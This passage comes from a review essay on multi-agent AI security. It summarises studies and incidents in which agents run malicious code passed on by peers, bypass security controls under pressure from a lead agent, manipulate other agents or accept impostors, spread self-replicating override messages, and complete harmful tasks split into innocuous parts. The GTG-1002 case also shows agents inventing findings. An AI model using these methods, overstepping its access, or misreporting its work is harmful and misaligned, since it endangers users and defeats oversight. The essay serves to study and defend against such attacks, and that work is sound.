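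The extra attempts also removed most of the difference between the routes. In the first version, twice as many models obeyed another agent as obeyed a direct request. In the current version the difference is one model, Llama 4, which refused all six direct prompts but ran four of them when they came through another agent. Across all 108 combinations of model and prompt on each route, the gap is about seven percentage points (last row of the table).

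The effect was larger in some models than this small average suggests. The four models that refused direct requests most often (Llama 4, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ran about 6 of 24 direct prompts, but 18 of 24 that came through another agent. The other fourteen ran most of the prompts either way, and slightly fewer when they came through an agent. Selecting the four models that ran the fewest direct prompts exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but a rise from a quarter to three quarters is hard to attribute to chance alone.

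Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security policies depending on who gives an instruction. The design does not isolate the effect of the sender, because other things also differed between the direct prompts and the requests from another agent. The direct prompts surrounded the command with pushy language, such as demands to act immediately and without confirmation, which could alert a model, while the second agent received only the command. The second agent's instructions also differed, telling it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. In the first version, the direct test also asked the model to assess whether the text was malicious and to run it only if it seemed safe, but the second agent was not asked to do this.

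No condition had a human send the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions, so the effect of the sender's identity was not isolated. The models may trust their peers, or they may have found it harder to recognise a malicious command once the suspicious wording was gone. The agent that ran the command did not see the warning signs; only the other agent did.

A further test favours the second explanation. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a much narrower tool, meant only to check whether another computer responds. Direct requests and tampered documents still got these models to run the harmful command. Requests from another agent never did, because the agent receiving the message took only the address it needed. If models gave special authority to requests from other agents, some of these requests should have worked too. When the narrow tool had an option for running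 other commands, the attack worked on all three models, even through another agent.

The safety rule in these experiments was also vague. The agents had instructions to complete tasks "efficiently and securely", but no rule against running programs of unknown origin, so they had to rely on their training to recognize the risk. Agents with an explicit prohibition might do better, but the study offers no evidence either way.

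### When one refusal is not enough

Triedman and colleagues studied a different problem, in which hostile content redirects a whole multi-agent system. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. A user asked the system to do something ordinary, such as open a file or look at a web page, but an attacker had prepared the content. A malicious web page got the systems to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. For some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack worked every time.

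Prompt injections from earlier research almost never worked against the same systems. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text involved. Agents exchange results, but also messages about the work, such as error reports and progress updates. An orchestrator uses these messages to decide which agent to call next. In their attacks, a sub-agent read the hostile content and passed on what looked like a routine report of a problem. The orchestrator then looked for a way around the problem, as it was designed to do.

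In this case, the orchestrator received a mistaken account of the situation from an agent whose job was to describe it, not an order or an argument against its rules. This is closest to a false claim of authority, although the claim was about facts. More suspicion is at best a partial remedy, because an orchestrator that distrusted all such reports could not coordinate anything.

In several cases the system carried on after an agent had refused for safety reasons. In an AutoGen run, the agent responsible for writing code refused to produce anything malicious. Another agent, whose job was to read files, then wrote a harmful program and labelled it as a dangerous example that nobody should execute. The label was correct, but a third agent did not act on it and executed the program.

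In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It created and read a harmless dummy file, noted that this was not what the user wanted, and then ran the original file. No other agent had persuaded it to abandon its caution, but the cautious approach had left its task unfinished.

In the AutoGen run, the code-writing agent kept to its rule and refused, but the system found another agent that could do the same job. Testing the code-writing agent alone would have correctly shown that it refuses such requests, but not that the system could get around the refusal. A refusal protects the system only if the orchestrator treats it as a decision about the task, rather than as a fault to be fixed by assigning the work to another agent.

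These runs are anecdotes that Triedman and colleagues chose to illustrate how a refusal can fail. The 45% to 64% range is better evidence, but it applies to systems that can run code, under default settings and with an attacker supplying the content.

### Pressure from a lead agent

In March 2026, the security company Irregular published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which describes tests in a simulated company called MegaCorp with its own servers and applications. Agents based on ordinary frontier models performed three routine tasks, with no outside attacker involved. One task was document research, in which a lead agent coordinated sub-agents working as analysts.

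According to the Irish Examiner's *‘Exploit every vulnerability’*, the lead agent was instructed to be a "strong manager" of two sub-agents and to have them "creatively work around any obstacles". Nobody told the agents to bypass security controls or use cyberattack methods. When a user asked when the company's chief executive would step down, the lead agent reportedly pressed its sub-agents to get past the checks blocking the answer. Across Irregular's tests, agents published passwords and overrode anti-virus software.

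This case is the closest to a plain order, because the lead agent had authority to assign work and a person had told it to be forceful. It turned a vague encouragement into pressure on the sub-agents, which had no way of knowing that no human had asked for an intrusion. The override began partly with the person who wrote the instruction about obstacles, but the agents went from "creatively" to breaking into something on their own.

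The effect of having several agents is harder to determine. Of the four contributing factors Irregular names, only feedback loops between agents require more than one agent. The other three (broad freedom to act, a sense of agency, and cues and obstacles in the environment) could also affect an agent working alone. A single agent given the same instruction might have gone just as far, and only a comparison run could settle that.

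### Six agents and twenty researchers

The experiments so far used short tasks in artificial settings. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues let six agents run for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them and try to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine through OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. The agents had e-mail accounts and joined group chats on Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one chat server and used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira shared another and used Claude Opus 4.6.

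Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled it. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. They could in principle act on a schedule without being asked, but they rarely did, and people started most of what happened.

In the case that Shapira and colleagues call agent corruption, a researcher who was not Ash's owner suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for running the chat server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one of these, a security test day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent Flux a manipulative e-mail to try to make it shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned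 members, and Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained what the document meant, without being told to. If Jarvis had adopted the constitution, the researcher could have directed two agents by editing one file. Shapira and colleagues document that Ash shared the link and tried to shut down Flux, but not that Flux shut down or that the researcher took control of Jarvis. The case is good evidence that a person can turn one agent against others, but weak evidence that the others will comply.

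The researcher also relied more on persuasion than on orders. The researcher had no authority over Ash and did not gain any by pretending to be its owner. Ash had helped to write the rules, so later additions looked like part of something it had already accepted. An agent that checks each new instruction for signs of manipulation could miss this, because the agreement came long before the harmful instruction.

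Another researcher did pretend to be the owner, by changing their Discord display name to match. In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the name. It deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the impostor administrative control. Ash could evidently detect a false claim of authority, but it needed information that was missing from the second conversation. A sub-agent that starts each assignment with an empty context always lacks information from earlier conversations.

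The most encouraging case involves two agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher separately asked each to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later sent a routine reminder to check e-mail, both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Although nobody had told them to compare their experiences, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the same person was making the same series of requests to both of them, starting with legitimate research questions and moving on to their files. Mira asked their owner how cautious to be, accepted Doug's reasoning, and said it would refuse such requests from that researcher in future.

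Doug had no authority over Mira, so this was also persuasion, this time toward safety. Doug offered evidence that Mira lacked and could partly check against its own experience. Agents that could not influence each other would have lost this benefit. But Mira changed its policy because a peer told it that someone was dangerous, and a mistaken or dishonest peer could have sent a very similar warning about an innocent person.

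Agreement between the two agents did not always mean they were right. In a further test, a researcher e-mailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the message as a trick. But they checked their judgement by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and took its reassurance as proof. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account and would have reached the same conclusion, with the same confidence, if the e-mail had been true.

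Agents in the study also clearly refused some requests. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a message instructing other agents to send their identifiers to a stranger and spread a false alarm. The agent refused every time, whether the researcher used disguised text, an image containing instructions or false claims that the safety settings were off. Attempts to get agents to forge an e-mail's sender or tamper with stored e-mails also failed.

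These cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents comply. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures can happen, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed with the impersonation attack before one found a way to make it work. In a later web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels. The failures are therefore better evidence about carelessly configured systems, of which there are presumably many, than about carefully configured ones.

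### Do the results apply to newer models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers had replaced by late 2026. Lupinacci and colleagues tested models that were current in mid-2025, and Triedman and colleagues published earlier that year. The most recent models here that can be identified by name are the Claude Opus 4.6 agents of February 2026. They recognised several manipulation attempts, but one of them, Mira, moved files for a stranger on request. The agent that fell for the constitution ran on Kimi K2.5, but the study was not designed to compare the two models on the same attack, so we cannot conclude that Claude would have resisted.

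There are some signs that the problem persists. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists three prominent cases from the past year. In one, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company, and in another, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. These incidents show that recent agents can act together against their developers' wishes, but they do not by themselves show that one agent overcame another's objection, because the agents may have been willing from the start.

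The Foundation also suggests that misbehaviour that develops during a task could be correlated across copies of the same model. If H and M run on the same model, an argument that convinced H is likely to convince M too, so M's agreement adds little as a second opinion. Using different models might help, although everybody's difficult requests could then end up with the weaker one.

Better training will probably reduce some causes of compliance more than others. A model can learn to give less weight to instructions in a tool output, treat urgency as a warning sign, and refuse requests that look hostile. The refusals in *Agents of Chaos* suggest that this training had had some effect by early 2026. But in Lupinacci and colleagues' study, the four models that were best at refusing direct requests lost most of their resistance when another agent passed the request on. If they failed because the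 message lacked warning signs, training them to react more strongly to such signs would not have helped much.

Even a very capable model is limited by the information it has. M can follow Anthropic's rule and treat H's message about an approved exception as an unconfirmed report, but it then needs a way to confirm the approval. If the firm hasn't provided one, M must either refuse every exception, including the genuine ones, or sometimes take H's word for it.

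## How does an override spread, and can agents be made resistant to it?

An override instruction that persuades the mail agent M to send one record threatens the whole system only if M also passes the instruction on. A false statement such as "management has suspended the rule on personnel data" could spread this way, because every agent that believes it has a reason to mention it to others. An override therefore spreads only if each agent both adopts and repeats it, and an agent may well do one without the other.

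### Messages, files and imitation

The simplest way for an override to spread is through a message that includes an instruction to pass it on, like a chain letter. An agent that follows the whole message then sends it to other agents.

An instruction can also spread through a file. Many agents lose their context when a session ends, so they keep notes in a memory file and load standing instructions from a configuration file when they start. If one agent changes such a file, every agent that later loads it gets the change, even if the agents never run at the same time. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one coding agent, misled by hostile text, could alter the configuration of another on the same machine. This makes permissions less reliable, because an agent that can edit another agent's permissions file can change what the software enforces.

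An override can spread by imitation, without any instruction, because an agent that would not think of a forbidden shortcut itself may still take it once it looks like the normal way to work. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested something close to this with 20 simulated workplace tasks. Given an ordinary assignment, the four main models took the harmful action in 0% to 5% of tasks. When they resumed work in which the harmful step was already under way, they completed that step in 40% to 95% of tasks. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when a user asked for the same harm directly.

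Each of these percentages comes from only 20 runs. The researchers also used a modified model to write the unsafe history, which they presented to the agent as its own earlier work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents continue behaviour that looks established than that they copy their peers. The conduct that spread on an unauthorised message board in July 2026 may be an example of agents copying real peers.

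### A simple branching model

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a process grows. Suppose that k agents read each carrier's message, and that each reader adopts and repeats it with probability p. The expected number of new carriers per carrier is then

R = kp

With k = 4 and p = 0.3, R is 1.2, and the number of carriers grows by 20% per round on average. If p falls to 0.2, R is 0.8, and the number shrinks by 20% per round on average. The expected total, including the first carrier, is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A modest improvement in each agent's resistance can thus limit an override to a few agents when it could otherwise have caused an outbreak.

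Even when R is above 1, an outbreak can die out by chance. With R = 1.2, about 60% would, most of them early. A firm that has seen two or three incidents die out therefore can't conclude that its system is below the threshold.

Wu and colleagues use a fuller version, in which carriers can recover or be isolated. Spread then depends on how many agents a carrier reaches before either happens, so catching carriers sooner has the same effect as giving them fewer contacts. Agents may also have more contacts than anyone intended. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that one popular tool placed supposedly separate runs on a shared network, where one run could read another's data. A different tool's default set-up blocked this.

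The branching model assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same language model. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 copies of one model started a software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

In a network of 1,000 connected agents with p = 0.2, the expected total is still about 5 carriers if the agents decide independently. If instead all the agents adopt one message in five and none adopt the other four, the average p is still 0.2, but the expected total is about 200, because one message in five spreads to all 1,000 agents. Real systems presumably fall between these cases, since agents with the same model still have different contexts. But a firm can't tell which case it is in from an average adoption rate measured in testing.

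The model also assumes that p stays the same from one agent to the next. In practice, an agent may reword the message, fail to pass it on, or receive it again from several peers, and this repetition could make the message more persuasive or more suspicious.

### Self-repeating prompts

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of an override spreading between agents, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari placed hostile text in an e-mail, PDF or web page that the first agent in a line had to read. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an ordinary injected instruction rarely got past two agents. A version that included a command for each agent to repeat it spread further, although it succeeded about 20% less often than when the agents shared their full message history.

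They also simulated towns in which agents met in random pairs, starting with one carrier. All agents in a town of 10 were carriers by turn 4.7 on average, and all agents in a town of 50 by about turn 11. Growth was nearly exponential at first and slowed as fewer agents were left to reach. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, which retrieved only three memories at a time, partly according to how important a model had rated them. The hostile text included a trick that raised its own rating, and without that trick the spread died out within about three turns.

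Lee and Tiwari's comparison is somewhat confusing, because they describe GPT-4o as the more resistant model in some places and GPT-3.5 Turbo in others. Their breakdown of failed attacks suggests an explanation. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had mostly ignored the hostile text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often garbled it or done nothing useful. A weak model can stop an infection because it handles the text badly, and this protection disappears as models improve.

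Lee and Tiwari tried labelling every message from an agent with that agent's name, so that the next agent would not mistake it for a user's request. The label alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, it cut the success rate to 3%, and combined with a special symbol that marked text from agents, it blocked every attack. The symbol alone had also blocked every attack at first, but 76% of attempts succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack. A defence that blocks every attack in a test may still fail against attacks that were not tried.

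### Mind viruses

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, puts newer models through a harder test. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. The researchers had a language model write candidate messages, kept those that spread best, and had the model vary them over several generations.

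In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to spread an ideology. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. Concern for the welfare of whales or of AI systems spread among agents running on most of the models tested. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents dropped their coding work and wrote scripts to preserve the message. The most serious action, an attempt to reach the settings of the machine's cloud host, occurred in one of 20 trials.

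The ideologies rarely spread when the original carrier could reach only one agent, which then had to convince the others. The speed of the first round is therefore not a reliable measure of p, because much of the spread in the connected team came directly from the original carrier, which had been designed to persuade.

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired each carrier with a new agent and wiped the agents' contexts between meetings, so that only files survived. The messages now asked for actions, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. How often an infected agent passed the message on depended on where it had stored it. Among infected agents, 88% copied the message into a file that the software loads into their standing instructions, and they infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent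 17% of the time. When they failed, it was usually because they never mentioned the message.

Together these rates give a p of about one half, so the number of carriers would grow if each carrier met more than two new agents. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore probably help a lot, even if they were still as easy to persuade.

Ideologies often changed as agents passed them on. One message about the dominance of American technology turned into a remark about depending on a particular kind of processor and operating system, and it kept spreading just as well. The evolved messages that lasted longest avoided such changes by including a request that each agent copy them word for word. Rewording hinders anyone trying to spread a specific override, but it is less reassuring for a firm, because a harmless message could in principle become harmful in the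 same way.

Resistance varied between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune even as the first carrier, refusing the message in its own instructions and warning the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attempt to evolve a message that made agents reveal secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. A firm's tests of its agents against one kind of message may therefore not predict how they respond to another.

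However, adding a short paragraph to an agent's instructions, warning of self-spreading patterns of thought, made it almost totally immune. The warning worked even when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded the carrier to remove the message from its own files. The message spread less when agents had a coding task, mostly because carriers failed to pass it on while working on the task. Agents were also less susceptible when they believed that messages came from a social network.

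Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited risk. Their methods failed to produce a successful virus in an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, unless conventional malware did part of the spreading. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence that any was very successful. Their conclusion seems fair for messages that include a request to copy them, though the search method was basic and a determined attacker might do better.

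It is less reassuring about the example firm. A warning can single out a request that an agent copy a message into its own instructions, because such requests are unusual. If H tells M that management has approved an exception, the message contains no such request. M might repeat it to another agent simply because it seems useful, and a warning about self-spreading ideas may not make M more suspicious.

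### Influence through unrelated words

Some influence contains nothing that a warning or a filter could catch. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used the fact that a language model can associate a number with an unrelated concept. For example, the small model Qwen2.5-7B is more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when it prefers the number 613. The researchers told the first in a line of six agents to love such a number and pass that preference on. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

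The last agent still named the lion about three times as often as the model normally would, averaged over ten numbers. But conversations about random numbers also raised the rate. Compared with those conversations, the last agent named the lion only about twice as often, while the first agent named it twenty times as often. Of the ten animals tested, all or nearly all showed a statistically significant difference from random numbers in the first three agents, but only three did in the last.

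A test of truthfulness showed a much smaller effect. After a three-agent conversation, numbers chosen to make the model less truthful lowered the third agent's score on a quiz about common misconceptions by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with numbers chosen to make it more truthful. An explicit instruction to misbehave lowered the model's score by about 15 points. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore show that a bias can pass through agents that never received the original instruction, but not that this could make an agent drop a safety rule. The effect also weakened at each step, so it would be unlikely to spread to a growing number of agents.

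The associations are specific to a model, so a number that one model associates with lions may have no particular association for another. A related effect, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's training data, also seems to depend on the models involved. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the evidence for this effect is limited to pairs of the same model, with mixed results across different models. Using several models in one system would probably make it harder for an override to spread this way.

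### What resistance costs

Making every agent more suspicious lowers p, but it can also make agents refuse legitimate requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents had started their normal work, one received a message designed to make the laboratory cause an explosion. They measured robustness as the share of simulations without an explosion. To measure cooperation, they separately gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often the agents complied.

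They tested two kinds of defence. One added general safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, inserted a false memory of receiving a different malicious request and handling it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns other agents.

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
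| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive implanted memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active implanted memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Most of the differences in robustness among the defences are too small to rank them, given standard errors of two to three points. The difference in cooperation is much clearer, since safety instructions reduced it a great deal and implanted memories did not measurably reduce it. Measuring only explosions would have made the two kinds of defence seem about equally good.

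Results varied widely between the models behind these averages, and only some combinations of model and defence showed a trade-off between robustness and cooperation. Active safety instructions raised the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from 80.6% robustness to 100%, but its cooperation fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. With the passive implanted memory, the same model also reached 100% robustness and kept all of its cooperation. The memory left GPT-4o mini's robustness unchanged at 50%, while the active instructions raised it to 86.1%. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less robust.

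Peigné and colleagues do not establish why the memories worked better. One plausible reason is that an example shows an agent what a dangerous request looks like, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual. The result also fits the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a history of harmful work led agents to continue it. The memories gave agents a history of refusing harm, which led them to refuse again.

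The study covers only one kind of attack in one simulated laboratory, with simple malicious messages and models from 2024. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, because an agent could refuse most of them and still do its ordinary job well. But the measure is relevant to M, because a genuine exception to the rule on personnel data would look like an odd request.

### Detecting a peer that lies

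An agent that could tell reliable peers from unreliable ones would not have to either trust everyone or suspect everyone. Anthropic tested this in 2026 by having a model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said.

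Newer models did better, coming closer to an ideal strategy of ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This is encouraging, since the models had to work out for themselves that there was a liar. But the lies were about facts in the world, not whether a safety rule applied, and the model always had other reports to compare. If M hears about an exception only from H, it has no other report to check against H's.

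Anthropic also tested the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong one, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because agents did not press the facts that only they knew, or because the others stuck with the apparent consensus.

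Making agents more suspicious in general would make them less likely to accept a false exception, but probably more likely to dismiss a correct warning. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, Mira became more careful because it believed a warning that only Doug had given. An agent trained to discount claims that contradict its instructions and come from a single source might ignore a false exception from H, but it might also ignore a peer that has correctly noticed an attack.

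## How can a group of agents do what none of its members could or would do?

In the example firm, the help-desk agent H, the records agent R and the mail agent M can together release a personnel record, even if no agent persuades another to ignore a safety rule. If R's answer reaches M as a few ordinary sentences in a draft letter, M may send them without recognising them as personnel data.

There are at least four ways a group of agents can do what none of its members could or would do alone. Three of them extend what the agents are able to do. Members can combine different permissions or skills, they can share discoveries so that each builds on what the others have found, and some can accept failure at their own task so that the rest learn from it. The fourth way gets around what agents are unwilling to do: somebody divides a task so that no agent sees its purpose, and the agents contribute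 to something they would have refused as a whole.

### Combining permissions and skills

Suppose a task needs a set of permissions T, and agent i has the set Pᵢ. An agent can do the task alone only if its own set contains all of T. A group of n agents needs only

T ⊆ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

which means that somebody in the group has each permission. Each agent must also do its part when another asks. One new agent can therefore make many tasks possible at once, namely all those for which only its permission was missing. Before the example firm installed M, H and R could spread personnel data inside the firm, but they had no way to send it to anyone outside.

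Firms have long divided permissions between employees as a safeguard, for example by having one person enter a payment and another approve it. This works because the second person would have to join a fraud knowingly, and most people would refuse or at least hesitate. Agents can defeat this safeguard if the approving agent mistakes a fraudulent request for routine work.

Skills combine in a similar way, especially when the agents run on different models. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that, in experiments with eight agents, mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. GPT-4o relied more on its own observations, while GPT-5.4 gave more weight to alternative interpretations.

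### Sharing discoveries

Suppose a task has three steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of finding each step.

| Arrangement | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| 50 isolated agents, at least one of which succeeds | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% |
| 50 agents that share what they find | (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)³ ≈ 98% |

The isolated agents succeed only if one of them finds all three steps, while the sharing agents succeed if they find all three between them. It would take almost 4,200 isolated agents to match the 50 sharing agents' chance of success.

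This comparison makes sharing look more remarkable than it is, because isolated agents waste every partial discovery. A single agent that kept notes and could try each step 50 times would also succeed about 98% of the time. In that case, the group mainly adds speed, since its members can work simultaneously. Speed can still matter a lot, for example when a defender is trying to respond or when each agent's run has a time limit.

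The calculation assumes that an agent's success at one step is independent of its success at other steps and of other agents' success. Copies of one model probably don't succeed or fail independently of each other. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

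If the 50 copies fall into ten clusters whose members always find the same steps, sharing succeeds only 28% of the time. If all 50 always act alike, the group is no better than one agent and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Agents with different contexts or instructions should do better than that, and a mixture of models may help further. But adding more agents will not help if none of the models can do one of the steps.

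In August 2026, Anthropic tested sharing on a real problem by having 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents had identical instructions, and each had its own virtual machine, but they could coordinate on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

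With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million.

Most of this threefold advantage can be explained by where the agents were allowed to search, rather than by teamwork. The independent agents had to stay in the core code of each project, but roughly half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token when it counts only flaws in the core code. By a rough calculation, the group still comes out ahead, at about 4.9 core-code flaws per million tokens, even when the tokens it spent on other code are included. But the group had both a forum and the freedom to choose where to search, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

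Anthropic also calls the two methods complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But those 12 were more than half of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found and only a small share of the group's, so the group's search added much more to the independent agents' results than the reverse. The choice of model probably mattered at least as much as the method, since a coordinating group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

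The agents in the group showed some signs of real teamwork. They built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that coordination already matters more in real attacks than in this experiment. Independent agents can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attack may depend on connecting several flaws, and one agent can tell another what kind to look for. A group can also act more often before defenders respond. Both points seem plausible, though the Foundation gives no measurements for either.

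### Failing so that others can learn

Agents can also share the results of failed attempts. Suppose 50 agents each get one attempt at a task. A known approach works half the time. Of ten untried approaches, one always works and the other nine never do. If each agent considered only its own chance of success, it would choose the known approach, and about 25 would succeed. If the agents instead test the untried approaches in turn and report what happened, four or five fail on average before one finds the approach that works. The remaining 45 or so then succeed.

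Most agents that go first accept worse odds than they need to. A person might hesitate to do this if failure would count against them, but an agent whose instructions or training favour the group has less reason to hesitate. Some of OpenAI's agents ran self-sacrificing experiments of this kind in July 2026.

Controls that apply to one agent at a time are weaker when agents share what they learn. If a firm stops an agent after a failed attempt, the agent's report may already be on a forum or in a shared folder, where the next agent can use it. An evaluator who scores each agent separately may also mistake the early failures for incompetence, even though later agents succeed because of them.

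### Dividing a task to hide its purpose

Decomposition means dividing a task into parts, none of which reveals the overall purpose. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured what a person could gain by dividing tasks between a strict, capable model and a weaker, more compliant one. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of 300 requests for code containing a deliberate security flaw.

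Jones and colleagues also divided the task but gave every part to the same model, which raised Llama's success rate only from 2.0% to 3.3% and left Opus at zero. The gain therefore came from combining the two models, because Opus had the skill and Llama would comply. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B already wrote the flawed code 24% of the time alone and reached 50% with help from Opus, while Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, went from 25% to 31%. GPT-4 graded all of these results. Every model in the study is now several generations old.

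More recent models remain vulnerable to decomposition in a somewhat different test. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven models 253 harmful workplace tasks, such as falsifying records, first whole and then split into parts. The same model did every part of a task but had no memory of the other parts, much like a series of sub-agents that each see only one assignment.

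| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six of the models | 88% to 96% | 6% to 17% |
| Fully completed, same six models | at most 3% | 43% to 68% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

The six models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so stronger safety training has not solved the problem. When a divided task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for only 3% to 32% of these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer harmful tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, although more capable models might be expected to make fewer mistakes and complete more. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, and the pattern may not last.

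It is hard to say that the models should have refused. Three separate safety filters classified about 97% of the individual parts as harmless, and human reviewers who checked a sample mostly agreed. An agent that refused such requests would also refuse much ordinary office work. To do better, it would need to know more about what the parts were for.

Attackers have already used decomposition outside the laboratory. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code agents against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate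 on their own and gave them to sub-agents. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

The agents took part partly because the work was divided among them and partly because the operators lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. The agents often overstated their findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the operators had to check the results.

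It is unclear how much the attackers gained from using several agents, beyond being able to work on several targets at once, because Anthropic could see only what happened on its own models and had no single-agent version of the attack to compare it with. But the case shows that a capable attacker found it useful to split the attack into smaller tasks, and that the safeguards on each agent did not prevent the intrusions. The activity went undetected for some time.

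### When nobody intends to hide anything

In the decomposition studies and the GTG-1002 campaign, the harmful purpose came from a person. The study by Anthropic and MATS, in which a team of agents designed a predatory lending campaign, suggests that agents can lose sight of a task's purpose even without such a person. That study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), based its ten consultancy tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. Its two software tasks were to build a news recommender and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

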